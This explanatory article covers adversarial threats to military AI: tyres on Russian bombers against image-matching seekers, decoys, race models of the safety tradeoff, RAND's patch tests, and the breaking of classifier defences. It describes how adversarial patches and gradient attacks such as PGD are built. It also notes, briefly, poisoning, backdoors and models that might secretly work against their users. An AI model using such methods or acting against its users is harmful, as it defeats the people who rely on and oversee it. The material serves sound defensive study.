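# Adversarial opponents and the robustness of military AI

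## The argument that an enemy makes robustness part of performance

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that used to need human perception or judgement. Some systems pick out vehicles and aircraft in images. Others guide a drone through the last part of its flight after it loses contact with its operator. Decision-support systems gather information and propose targets or plans to human commanders. All these uses are well past trials. In *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), a Foreign Policy magazine article, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI to help plan operations.

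All software can fail through bugs, bad data or bad luck. On a battlefield, opponents can also make it fail deliberately. They hide, build decoys, jam signals and plant false information, as they did long before computers. Many people who write about defence draw the hopeful conclusion that an enemy makes robustness part of performance.

1. Opponents search for weaknesses in the systems they face.
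2. Brittle systems, which work well only in familiar conditions, have weaknesses that an opponent can find cheaply.
3. Weaknesses that an opponent exploits lose battles.
4. So robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change or an enemy interferes, is itself combat capability.

If the conclusion holds, safety work also increases combat power, a relationship usually called complementarity, as opposed to a trade-off. Even a general who cared only about winning would then pay for robust systems.

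*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence white paper, points out that an adversary can use spoofed sensors, decoys, electronic interference or biased training data to probe for exactly the conditions that testers left out. This first premise is hard to dispute, and it changes what a test result means. Suppose a classifier fails on one input in ten thousand. That is an excellent record if inputs arrive by chance, but it is little reassurance if an enemy can find an input that fails and present it repeatedly.

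How easily an opponent can find a weakness depends on the system. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a paper on autonomous hacking programs, acknowledges that large models mishandle unusual inputs and that a deceptive enemy makes this worse. But it adds that a hacking program has a more tractable environment than a machine operating in the physical world, because computers exchange network traffic in well-specified formats. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military AI does not always apply to another. Evidence about a drone's camera may be of little use in assessing a planning tool.

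The third premise also needs a qualification. A force that loses an engagement because an enemy exploited a weakness does not necessarily lose the battle. That depends on what else the force has, including people who notice that something is wrong. The same white paper recommends a cautious fallback mode for such moments, which hands control back to the operator as soon as connectivity or confidence returns.

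### Terms

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when its inputs or surroundings change, whether by chance or by an enemy's design. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a target-recognition system that excels in clear weather but might fail in fog or against adversarial camouflage. Brittleness is the opposite, a sharp loss of performance under small or unfamiliar changes. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes a brittle system as one that functions well within some bounds and poorly outside them. Lohn argues that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern image recognition, are not certain to do either. Testers therefore can't simply map the safe conditions and tell troops to use the system only in those.

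Even without an enemy, fog can cause distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data a system encounters in use. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates performance on data like the training data from performance on data with some variation. For data that differ significantly from anything in training, the measure is whether the model can identify them as different.

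Testers can estimate how much an enemy's attack would reduce a system's performance by comparing two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of correct outputs when nobody is attacking. Robust accuracy is the share of correct outputs under the strongest attack within a stated limit, such as a maximum size for a printed patch. The tester chooses this limit, and an enemy may exceed it.

An attack during use changes the model's inputs but not the model itself, for instance with an adversarial example, which is an input altered to make the model make a mistake. An attack during training, or data poisoning, corrupts the data the model learns from and can leave a hidden flaw that the attacker triggers months later.

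A targeted failure is one that an opponent can cause and gains from. The scope of the argument depends on this definition.

### An invented example

Two imaginary target-recognition systems illustrate the tradeoff. System A is right 95% of the time when it isn't under attack and 10% of the time when it is. System B is right 85% of the time without an attack and 55% of the time under one. B's designers accepted a loss of ten percentage points in normal accuracy to gain 45 under attack. These figures are made up, but the tradeoff is realistic. In laboratory work on image classifiers, making a system more resistant to attack has usually reduced its normal accuracy to some extent.

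Let *q* be the share of engagements in which the enemy attacks the system. A is then correct 95 − 85*q* per cent of the time, and B is correct 85 − 30*q* per cent of the time. The two are equal when 10 = 55*q*, so B is better once *q* exceeds 10/55, or about 18 per cent. A leads by 90.75 to 83.5 if the enemy attacks in 5 per cent of engagements, but B leads by 70 to 52.5 if it attacks in half of them.

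A real enemy chooses when to attack, rather than attacking at a fixed rate as this assumes. Suppose each attack takes enough effort that the enemy attacks only when it would reduce accuracy by more than 40 points. An attack would reduce A's accuracy by 85 points and B's by 30, so the enemy attacks only A. A's accuracy is then 10%, while B's remains 85%.

| Cost of an attack to the enemy | System A delivers | System B delivers |
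| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 points | 10% (attacked) | 55% (attacked) |
| Between 30 and 85 points | 10% (attacked) | 85% (left alone) |
| Over 85 points, or no attack possible | 95% (left alone) | 85% (left alone) |

The middle row supports the argument most strongly. B's robustness makes the attack a poor use of the enemy's time, so B's 55% never applies. The bottom row is just as important, because there the ten points B gives up for robustness bring no benefit and A is the better weapon.

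A little robustness may not be enough to deter an attack. If B got only 15% right under attack, the enemy would gain 70 points by attacking, still more than the 40 points' worth of effort an attack takes, and B would do only 5 points better than A. Repetition can also reduce the effort per attack. An enemy that spends 40 points' worth of effort once to discover a trick, and then uses it in a hundred engagements, spends only 0.4 points' worth on each and will attack both systems. B still does better in that case, getting 55% right against A's 10%.

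The example also assumes that somebody can build B. Scharre doubts this for current systems, writing in Foreign Policy that robust defences against attacks on AI do not yet exist. The example also treats all errors as equal, so a missed tank counts as much as a strike on a hospital. An enemy would weigh these errors differently, and the system's owner should too.

### Two predictions about what militaries will do

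Militaries may not buy robust AI even if robustness improves its performance against an enemy. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives reasons to expect either outcome. He rejects the term "arms race" because military spending doesn't fit it. One estimate put US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget, whereas the definition he uses requires total military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10% a year. He still thinks the competition is dangerous because the perception of a race alone could lead states to cut corners.

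Scharre sees "strong bureaucratic and institutional imperatives" for militaries to field robust and secure systems. Military specifications often require equipment to survive a wider range of conditions and shocks than commercial equivalents, even where this makes it heavier, larger or harder to use. Armed forces have therefore long traded other kinds of performance for robustness. Scharre also expects better testing to make AI more effective as well as safer, which is a modest form of the complementarity claim.

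His other forecast is a "race to the bottom" on safety. If a military fears that a rival will field AI first, it may accept risks it would otherwise refuse, and testing is the easiest thing to shorten. His main historical example is the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft. Four crashes during its development killed 30 US service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state. That hazard later caused the crash of April 2000, which killed 19.

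The Osprey is good evidence that militaries skip tests, but weaker evidence that rivalry makes them do so. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. Scharre's account includes no foreign competitor, and no enemy brought the aircraft down. Budget pressure may be enough to cause this much damage without a rival.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some direct laboratory evidence on rivalry. Participants adjusted their choices to their opponent's last move and their own place in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The result supports the pessimistic forecast only up to a point. Unsafe development in the game offered speed and a chance to catch up, but according to the argument about enemies, the unsafe option also loses fights on a battlefield. The game had no such penalty, so its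 results don't establish how people would respond to one.

Both of Scharre's forecasts could come true, because the two pressures act at different times. He notes that militaries lack the direct feedback on performance that markets give to companies. In peacetime an official faces the deadline daily but hardly sees the enemy's countermeasures. In the invented example, that official chooses as if *q* = 0, where A looks ten points better, and will discover the real value of *q* after the war has started. War provides that feedback, but Scharre thinks the temptation to cut corners could also become most acute then.

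In March 2026, he restated his position in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), writing that militaries will need rules for adopting AI because they will want weapons that function as intended, not because autonomy is inherently illegal or unethical. In the April article, he wrote more bluntly that "speed without reliability is worthless." Three months earlier, a Pentagon AI strategy had emphasized speed. He mostly supports that priority, provided that testing and assurance accelerate in parallel.

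Scharre's example in both pieces is the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. After the second incident, the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. The military lost the use of the weapon because it was unreliable, which is a real link between safety and capability. But this happened because users lost trust in the system, and in his account Iraqi deception played no part. The 2026 articles are also mainly advice. They explain why a military should pay for reliability but leave open whether it will.

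### Safety as a cost in formal race models

Economists and political scientists who model technology races mostly assume the opposite, that safety slows a competitor down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set the pattern. In its model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and its project then succeeds with probability *s* or causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Capabilities are drawn at random from a range with maximum *μ*, and enmity *e* measures how much a team minds a rival's success. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1 and two teams that each consider the other's victory as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), safety is one half, so the probability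 of disaster is also one half. Adding a third such team raises that probability to two thirds.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also subtracts safety from capability, but applies this to states competing for a dangerous military technology and gives the state with the higher score better odds instead of certain victory. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is its own *e*<sup>*mk*</sup> divided by the sum of both states' *e*<sup>*mk*</sup>, where *e* is the mathematical constant and *m* is a "decisiveness" parameter. When *m* is high, even a small lead matters a great deal, and a state can gain one by cutting safety. If two equal states start level and one cuts its safety by 0.2, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when *m* is 1, and to 88% when *m* is 10.

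Other papers model the tradeoff between safety and performance differently. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) have competitors divide their spending between the two, and they use the term "safety tax" for the burden in their title. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), safety research and capability research draw on the same computing power. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, so a firm can only be careful by waiting. Emery-Xu and colleagues, however, mention an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors in which investments in safety and in research progress are complementary goods.

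If the argument about enemies is right, safety lowers the score *c* − *s* by less than the full *s*. Suppose that better performance against an opponent makes up for a fraction *b* of what each unit of safety takes away. The score becomes *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*, and the steps Armstrong and colleagues follow now give *s* = *μ*/(*en*(1 − *b*)). (This extension is not in their paper.) For the two bitter rivals above, *b* = 1/4 raises safety from one half to two thirds, and *b* = 1/2 raises it to full safety. Robustness therefore doesn't have to recover all the performance it takes away, only enough that skimping on safety is no longer worth the risk.

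Even a favourable *b* may not leave the world safer. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors, describes an effect called risk compensation. A safety breakthrough makes a system of given performance less risky, and competitors respond by building more capable and riskier systems, sometimes cancelling the whole safety gain. The exception is a competitor already at the limit of attainable performance, who cannot use the extra safety to increase performance further. In a military setting, commanders who get a more robust classifier might give it jobs that they would have kept from a weaker one.

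A deeper difficulty is how these models define a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that it harms all states equally, as an escaped pathogen might. A rival has nothing to gain by causing such a disaster, so it won't look for the weakness that leads to one or exploit it in an attack, even if a state leaves that weakness in place. The value of *b* may therefore be close to zero for protection against shared disasters even when it is high for protection against decoys. A military under pressure would keep its protection against decoys and save money on protection against shared disasters.

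### Targeted failures only

The argument therefore covers only targeted failures, those that an opponent can cause and would gain from. Iraq presumably benefited when a Patriot battery destroyed a friendly aircraft, but on Scharre's account Iraq did nothing to cause this. A disaster that would ruin both sides is also excluded, because an opponent might be able to trigger it but would have every reason not to. When harm falls mainly on people outside the fight, an opponent's gain is uncertain and may consist only of propaganda.

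Only some of the dangers Scharre lists require an enemy. Enemies can poison training data, plant backdoors and feed systems malicious inputs, and his March article introduces these as the additional threats of "an adversarial context". The same article warns of models that make things up, models that confirm what an analyst already believes, and models that might secretly work against their own users. An enemy could benefit from any of these three problems, but they can occur without one, so a force could still have them all after hardening its systems against every known attack.

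Whether the argument applies to a particular failure depends on four facts: who caused it or could have caused it, whether an opponent gains from it, whether more robustness would have raised the system's performance, and whether anyone paid for that robustness. The last is the easiest to overlook, because a military may not buy something even when it has an excellent reason to.

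## Tyres on Russian bombers: deceiving automated target recognition in the field

In late August 2023, satellite photographs of Engels-2, a Russian bomber base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border, showed odd coverings on some of the parked aircraft, which sharper images soon showed were tyres. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* counted at least five Tu-95MS turboprop bombers and at least three Tu-160s with tyres on top of their fuselages. On some of the Tu-95s, the tyres extended along the wings. The practice spread to other bases. In October 2024, DroneXL (2024) relayed a Barents Observer report of up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

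The usual explanation is that the tyres confuse software that recognises aircraft by their shape, though the public evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. If the explanation is correct, the tyres are a clear attempt to cause a targeted failure, which would let Russia keep bombers it no longer manufactures.

### What is known about the tyres

The War Zone, a defence news site, based its argument mainly on timing. No tyres had appeared after repeated Ukrainian drone attacks on Engels-2, but they appeared just after Ukraine first used a version of its Neptune anti-ship missile against a target on land. A Ukrainian official told the site that this version finds its target by comparing an infrared picture with a stored one. Russia's Black Sea Fleet had earlier painted large parts of its ships black, apparently to break up their outlines, around the time Ukraine began firing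 Storm Shadow missiles, which use similar guidance.

Other observers had simpler explanations for the tyres. In *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*, a CNN report of September 2023, Cotovio and Mezzofiore quoted a researcher who thought the tyres might stop fragments from an explosion above the aircraft. A manufacturer of drones that Ukraine had used said that the tyres might reduce the heat signature, but that infrared cameras would still detect the aircraft. A NATO official believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones, but added, "We don't know if this will have any effect." CNN could not verify the tyres' purpose.

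A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, brought up the tyres at a think-tank discussion. She called them a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on an aircraft's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane." The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presented this as official confirmation of Russia's motive, but the remarks it quotes are about the effect of tyres on vision models, not Russia's reasons for using them. The remarks also include no model names or test results. Business Insider reported more cautiously that tyres "can" confuse weapons looking for a plane. A Russian military channel called Fighterbomber posted a picture of a tyre-covered strike fighter without explaining the tyres, according to The War Zone's *Russian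 Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires*.

Based on Moore's remark, tyres can probably degrade some recognition software, and the timing makes it plausible that Russia wanted this effect. None of these reports describes a missile or drone that missed because of a tyre. The two explanations are compatible, since a tyre that hides a wing's edge might also stop a fragment.

Ground crews have to remove the tyres before each flight and put them back afterwards, and The War Zone points out that the tyres would feed any fire a small drone started. A force that accepts these drawbacks probably expects some benefit, but armies have also put effort into protection that did little.

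### How a weapon finds its target in the last seconds

The land-attack Neptune works in steps, and each step gives an enemy a different opening:

1. Satellite navigation brings the missile to the area of the target. An enemy can jam or falsify the signal.
2. An infrared camera in the missile's nose takes pictures of the area ahead. An enemy can cover the target or change how much heat it gives off.
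3. Software compares these pictures with an image that the crew loaded before launch. An enemy can change the target's outline so that it no longer resembles the stored image.
4. If the match is good enough, the missile locks on and steers into the target. If not, missiles of this type generally abort the attack.

The camera emits nothing, so defenders get no warning from it, and radio jamming doesn't affect it. Deception is therefore one of the few defences against it.

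In the last step, the designers must choose how closely an object has to match a bomber before the missile attacks it. If they set this threshold high, a few tyres may be enough to make the missile abort, but if they set it low, the missile will more often attack something that only resembles a bomber. Russia has prepared for both settings. At Engels-2 it painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac, next to a real Tu-95 with tyres on top. Since no threshold defeats both tricks, the designers would need a comparison that separates real bombers from painted ones more reliably.

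Small attack drones usually depend more on a person. Commonly, the pilot steers by live video and marks the target on the screen. Software then tracks that patch of the picture from frame to frame and keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software doesn't need to recognise aircraft, so if the pilot marks a bomber with tyres on it, the tyres are just part of the pattern it tracks. A disguise has to fool the pilot before the target is marked, or change the target's appearance afterwards. Tyres matter much more if the drone has to recognise a bomber without the pilot's help.

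### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones smuggled into Russia and launched from wooden containers on trucks. According to an Associated Press report carried by This Is Tucson, each drone cost under $1,000 and the targets were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Ukraine said that it had destroyed or damaged more than 40 aircraft and caused $7 billion of damage, which Russia disputed. The Associated Press studied satellite photographs and found seven destroyed bombers at one base, Belaya. Liang (2025), relying on foreign officials and analysts of the images, estimated in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* that the raid destroyed 11 strategic bombers in total.

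Some of the aircraft had tyres on them, including an An-12 cargo plane identified by The Moscow Times (2025). But the raid was a poor test of whether the tyres worked, or of whether Ukraine's AI had learned to recognise aircraft despite them. American University (2025) describes pilots steering the drones towards parked bombers by live video, and a person has little trouble recognising a large aircraft under a few tyres. Ukraine's security service said that the pilots shared control with AI, but the task it described for the AI was to fly a planned route if a drone lost its signal, which doesn't require recognising anything.

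Some sources claim that AI played a larger role. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) mentions reports that Ukraine programmed the drones to hit the aircraft's weak spots, using old Russian planes in museums as training data. Litnarovych, in *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases*, attributes the story to the outlet Clash Report and names a museum in Poltava. If the story is true, Ukraine worked on improving the drones' recognition before the raid. But photographs of bare museum aircraft would mainly teach the software where to strike. To learn to ignore tyres, it would need real or simulated pictures of aircraft with tyres on them.

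The published figures give the number of aircraft but not how many drones found or missed their targets, so a hit rate can't be calculated from them. They do show how unequal the costs are. A Ukrainian commander who loses several drones to a disguise can afford to send more, but Russia can't replace a Tu-95. This weakens the case for spending much to make each drone's software robust.

### Decoys

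Tyres are meant to make software miss a real target, which is a false negative. A decoy causes the opposite error, a false positive, in which the enemy attacks something worthless. Ukraine has built wooden copies of HIMARS, an expensive American rocket launcher, to draw Russian missiles. Russia mixes unarmed drones with armed ones to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences. The War Zone judged in 2024 that Ukraine had used more physical decoys than Russia, and reported a painted submarine with a false sail at a Russian naval base.

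Many decoys fool people as well as software. A wooden launcher that looks right in a photograph may fool an experienced analyst. If nothing in the photograph gives the decoy away, a more robust neural network won't help, though more observation might. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 fighter would no longer be convincing enough. He wanted decoys that also imitate a real aircraft's signature and the "pattern of life" around it, presumably because enemy algorithms would filter out anything less. If so, better recognition by one side makes the other side's decoys more expensive, which is a benefit even when the decoys still work.

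### Patterns designed by computer

Russian ground crews appear to have placed their tyres by hand. An attacker with a copy of the enemy's recognition software could be more precise and design an adversarial patch. This is a printed or painted pattern that makes a detector overlook or misidentify an object that a person can see clearly.

The attacker starts with a pattern of random colours and pastes it onto many pictures of the target, varying the angle, size and brightness. For each picture, the detector gives a confidence that the target is present. Because the detector is a mathematical function, the attacker can calculate how a slight change to each colour in the pattern would raise or lower that confidence. The attacker makes the changes that lower it and repeats the process thousands of times. In symbols, the attacker seeks the pattern *p* that minimises the average of *f*(*A*(*x*,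 *p*, *t*)). Here *x* is a picture, *t* is a random choice of angle, size and brightness, *A* pastes the pattern into the picture using those settings, and *f* is the detector's confidence. The attacker averages over *t* because a pattern that works from only one position is useless against a moving camera.

Den Hollander and colleagues applied this idea to military camouflage in a 2020 paper on hiding equipment from aerial detectors. At RAND, an American research organisation, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether such patches would work in the physical world in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic work implies.

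Their field test used a Jeep as the valuable target. A drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet as it drove through desert and dense foliage, with and without printed patches, and they ran three detectors on the video. They gave the attacker every advantage, including complete knowledge of the detectors. When they added the patches to the images digitally, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches were much less effective. They could disrupt detection from low heights, for instance by making a detector identify the Jeep as two separate objects, but above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared.

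Surveillance aircraft fly far higher than that. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at realistic distances, so only a target that hardly moves could use one. They also calculate that if a patch on a vehicle fooled the detector in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames a second the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames look almost alike, so a patch that fools the detector in one will probably fool it in the next, and the real gaps could be much longer.

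The argument from distance is convincing for surveillance but much less so for the weapons in Ukraine, because an attacking drone must cross the last 100 feet, where the printed patches did have an effect. Zhang and colleagues also exempt large, stationary targets, such as a parked bomber, from their reassurance. A patch that fails to hide an aircraft from a satellite might still spoil the aim of a drone that has to find the wing by itself, though their test didn't cover that case.

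### How much an attacker needs to know

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the attacker needs too much knowledge. They tested this in a separate experiment on a small image classifier that classified 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. The attacker could change every pixel slightly, but had to build a substitute for any part of the system it did not know.

| What the attacker knows | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
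| --- | --- |
| The complete model | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the classifier's design and training data secret raised its accuracy under attack by only ten percentage points. An attacker who knew neither still reduced accuracy from 73% to 18%, which Zhang and colleagues admit is enough to disrupt an operation. They suggest that the attack carried over so well because the pictures in this public collection are very alike. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with different cameras, accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Collecting and labelling suitable pictures may be the main obstacle for an enemy, but that would only delay an attack on a system whose weaknesses are easy to guess.

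Attempts to make the classifier harder to attack also made it less accurate. Splitting the training data among three models, so that the defender could replace one whose details had leaked, made each model weaker. They scored 10% to 12% when attacked by an enemy who did not know their details, against 18% for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the pixels before classification made the attacks less effective but reduced ordinary accuracy by 20%. Both results resemble the tradeoff between systems A and B in the earlier example, though the split models did worse both in ordinary use and under attack.

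The strongest evidence for "cheaper and more effective" alternatives comes from tests of speaker recognition software, which identified Mandarin voices correctly 82% of the time. An optimised attack, which adds static that people can't hear, reduced this to 70%. Ordinary white noise reduced it to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. Both crude methods therefore did more damage, although the optimised attack had been designed against a different kind of speech software. The study contains no such comparison for vision, because the team didn't put nets or tyres on the Jeep. The bombers at Engels-2 suggest that Russia prefers cheap and crude methods for deceiving vision systems, but nobody has published how well they work.

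An enemy with access to the computers would have less need for patterns of any kind. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its inputs, if the attacker can get in. Zhang and colleagues left digital delivery out of their assessment partly because an intruder in the network could also do more destructive things than alter pictures.

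### Recognising a disguise that is new

A defender can train software to detect patches in pictures. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested such detectors on everyday photographs with ten styles of patch. The best detector was right about 99% of the time on styles included in its training. When they trained detectors on a single style and tested them on the other nine, the best averaged 80% on one collection of photographs and 77% on another. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the first result can give "a false sense of security", because nobody can predict which patches an enemy will use.

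When patches are rare, a detector with 80% accuracy raises mostly false alarms. If ten out of 1,000 pictures contained a patch, and the detector was right 80% of the time on pictures with and without patches, it would catch eight patches but also raise 198 false alarms. Analysts would have to check 206 pictures to find those eight, and the detector would still miss two.

The choice of recognition model made a larger difference in the same study. With a patch in the picture, the accuracy of an older network called ResNet-18 fell from 76% to 30%. The accuracy of a vision transformer, a newer type of network that relates distant parts of a picture to each other, fell only from 85% to 83%. The transformer was more accurate both with and without a patch, contrary to the tradeoff in the earlier example. The comparison somewhat favours the transformer, because the patches had been optimised against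 three older networks, including ResNet-18. An enemy who designed a patch for the transformer would probably do better. Developers usually try to prepare for such an enemy with adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training data.

A military can also plan to repair its software quickly. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem with electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and the faster side had the advantage. They expect a defender to need days or weeks to develop a fix but only hours to distribute it as a software update. Noticing the deception could take any length of time, because a successful disguise leaves no trace in the software's output.

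Moore also wanted troops to be able to label new pictures themselves and retrain a model on the spot. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day and break the model again. For example, if an enemy changes its disguise every 30 days and a force needs three days to notice and retrain, the force's software will be out of date 10% of the time. If retraining takes six months, the software will always be out of date. For this kind of deception, spending on labelling and retraining may add more combat power than spending on a model that is slightly harder to fool.

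### Radar, and a case where AI was the stronger part

*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) found that, for one type of radar, an older, simpler algorithm was less safe than a neural network. Millimetre-wave imaging, which airports use to look for weapons under clothing, sends out radio waves from many positions and records the echoes. An algorithm then reconstructs a picture from them. The attacker in this study places a transmitter near the target and adds false echoes to the real ones, so the picture is wrong before it reaches a person or a recognition program.

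The team compared five classical reconstruction algorithms with five that use machine learning, and measured how much power the attacker needed relative to the radar's own signal. To make an object vanish, the attacker needed on average 0.23 times the radar's power against the classical algorithms and 4.6 times against the learned ones. Much of that gap comes from one learned algorithm, which required more than 12 times the radar's power. But even the most easily fooled learned algorithm required about 1.6 times the radar's power, while the toughest classical one required less than 0.5 times. To replace the object with a different one, the attacker needed on average 0.38 times against the classical algorithms and 1.5 times against the learned ones.

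Dorje and colleagues nevertheless consider all ten algorithms vulnerable, since an attacker may well be able to supply this much power. Their test conditions were also very different from those on a battlefield. The target was about 23 centimetres from the radar, the attacker knew the whole system, and the team simulated the attacks using signals measured in the laboratory. Three of the learned algorithms worked only on simulated data. The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that AI is the weakest component, but it is little help in deciding which radar algorithm an air force should buy.

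Zhang and colleagues reached a compatible view of radar images taken from the air. They simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles. The reflectors appear as bright spots and cut the detector's score from 57 to 32 out of 100. After they retrained it on images with reflectors, it scored 56. Transmitters, which are more elaborate, could put false information anywhere in a radar image, but they would exploit the radar itself and deceive human analysts too.

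### When to improve the software and when to add a sensor

Whether better machine learning can defeat a deception depends largely on whether the sensor's data still contain enough information to recognise the target. One rough test is whether a trained person with plenty of time to study the same data would be fooled.

| Deception | Would it fool a trained person? | Most useful response |
| --- | --- | --- |
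| Tyres on a parked bomber, seen by an ordinary camera | Rarely | Retrain on disguised aircraft |
| A printed patch | Rarely | Examine the picture at several scales, detect patches |
| Small radar reflectors on a vehicle | Sometimes | Retrain, then look with a camera |
| A wooden launcher or a painted bomber | Often | Use another kind of sensor, watch for longer |
| False radar echoes | Usually | Check that the signal is genuine, use another kind of sensor |

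The effect on infrared seekers is harder to categorise. If tyres change the heat pattern enough, the outline of the wing may be missing from the image, in which case no amount of training would recover it.

Adding a second kind of sensor is a powerful defence because a trick usually works on only one kind. A printed patch does not fool a radar, and a sensor that measures height can reveal that a bomber painted on tarmac is flat. But the sensors have to be combined well. Zhang and colleagues use the example of an experimental Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and discarded her previous movements each time. A majority vote among the sensors would not have been a safe remedy, since according to Zhang and colleagues two of the three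 failed to identify her correctly. They recommend that a system keep following an object even while it is unsure what the object is.

Extra sensors also add weight and cost. A large surveillance aircraft can carry both a camera and a radar, and its operators can ask for another source to check what it sees. On a drone that costs less than $1,000, another sensor might cost as much as the rest of the weapon. While the radio link holds, relying on the drone's pilot to recognise a bomber covered in tyres is cheaper than adding a sensor.

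## Image classifiers: defences that were broken and the price of the one that held

When a cheap attack drone has lost contact with its pilot and carries no second sensor, only its software can recognise a disguised target. For more than a decade, researchers have tried to stop attackers from fooling image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into fixed categories. They have proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of those they examined. One method, adversarial training, has held up under repeated attack, but a classifier trained this way usually makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

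### Why attack is easier than defence

Before testing a defence, researchers have to decide which changes to a picture the attacker may make. Usually the attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to a small amount, *ε*. The most common test set is CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten categories such as aeroplanes, ships and dogs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255, and *ε* is usually 8. A person would hardly notice such a change, but it allows up to 17 settings for each value, or roughly 10<sup>3,780</sup> versions of a single photograph. A classifier is robust on that photograph only if it labels every version correctly.

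The attacker doesn't have to search blindly either. As with the printed patches that RAND tested, an attacker who has the model can calculate its gradient, which shows how a slight change to each colour value would raise or lower the model's error. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), uses the gradient repeatedly:

1. Start from a random version of the picture within the limit.
2. Calculate the gradient at that point.
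3. Move every colour value a small step in the direction that increases the error.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than *ε* from the original.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, often dozens of times.

The attacker also moves second, after the defender has committed to a design, and so can study the defence and build an adaptive attack, one made for that particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that this makes the burden of proof unequal, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while its designer must show that no attack can succeed.

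Most of this research assumes that the attacker has a complete copy of the model. That assumption is more reasonable for a weapon than for a company whose model never leaves its own servers, because an enemy may recover a weapon that failed to explode.

### Nine defences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine defences could withstand an attacker who knew the whole model. Seven had the same weakness, which the researchers called obfuscated gradients. These seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, but altered pictures that fooled the classifier still existed.

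Designers hid the gradient in several ways, and Athalye and colleagues found a way around each. Some designers added a step that cleaned the picture before classification and had no usable gradient. Since a cleaned picture looks almost the same as the original, the attackers ran the cleaning step normally but calculated the gradient as if the step left the picture unchanged. Other designers altered the picture or the network at random, so that the gradient was different each time, and the attackers averaged over many random draws. A few defences put the picture through such a long series of computations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. For those, the attackers rewrote the problem in different variables to avoid the long series.

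These attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. Four of the seven, used alone, left the classifier with 0% accuracy under attack.

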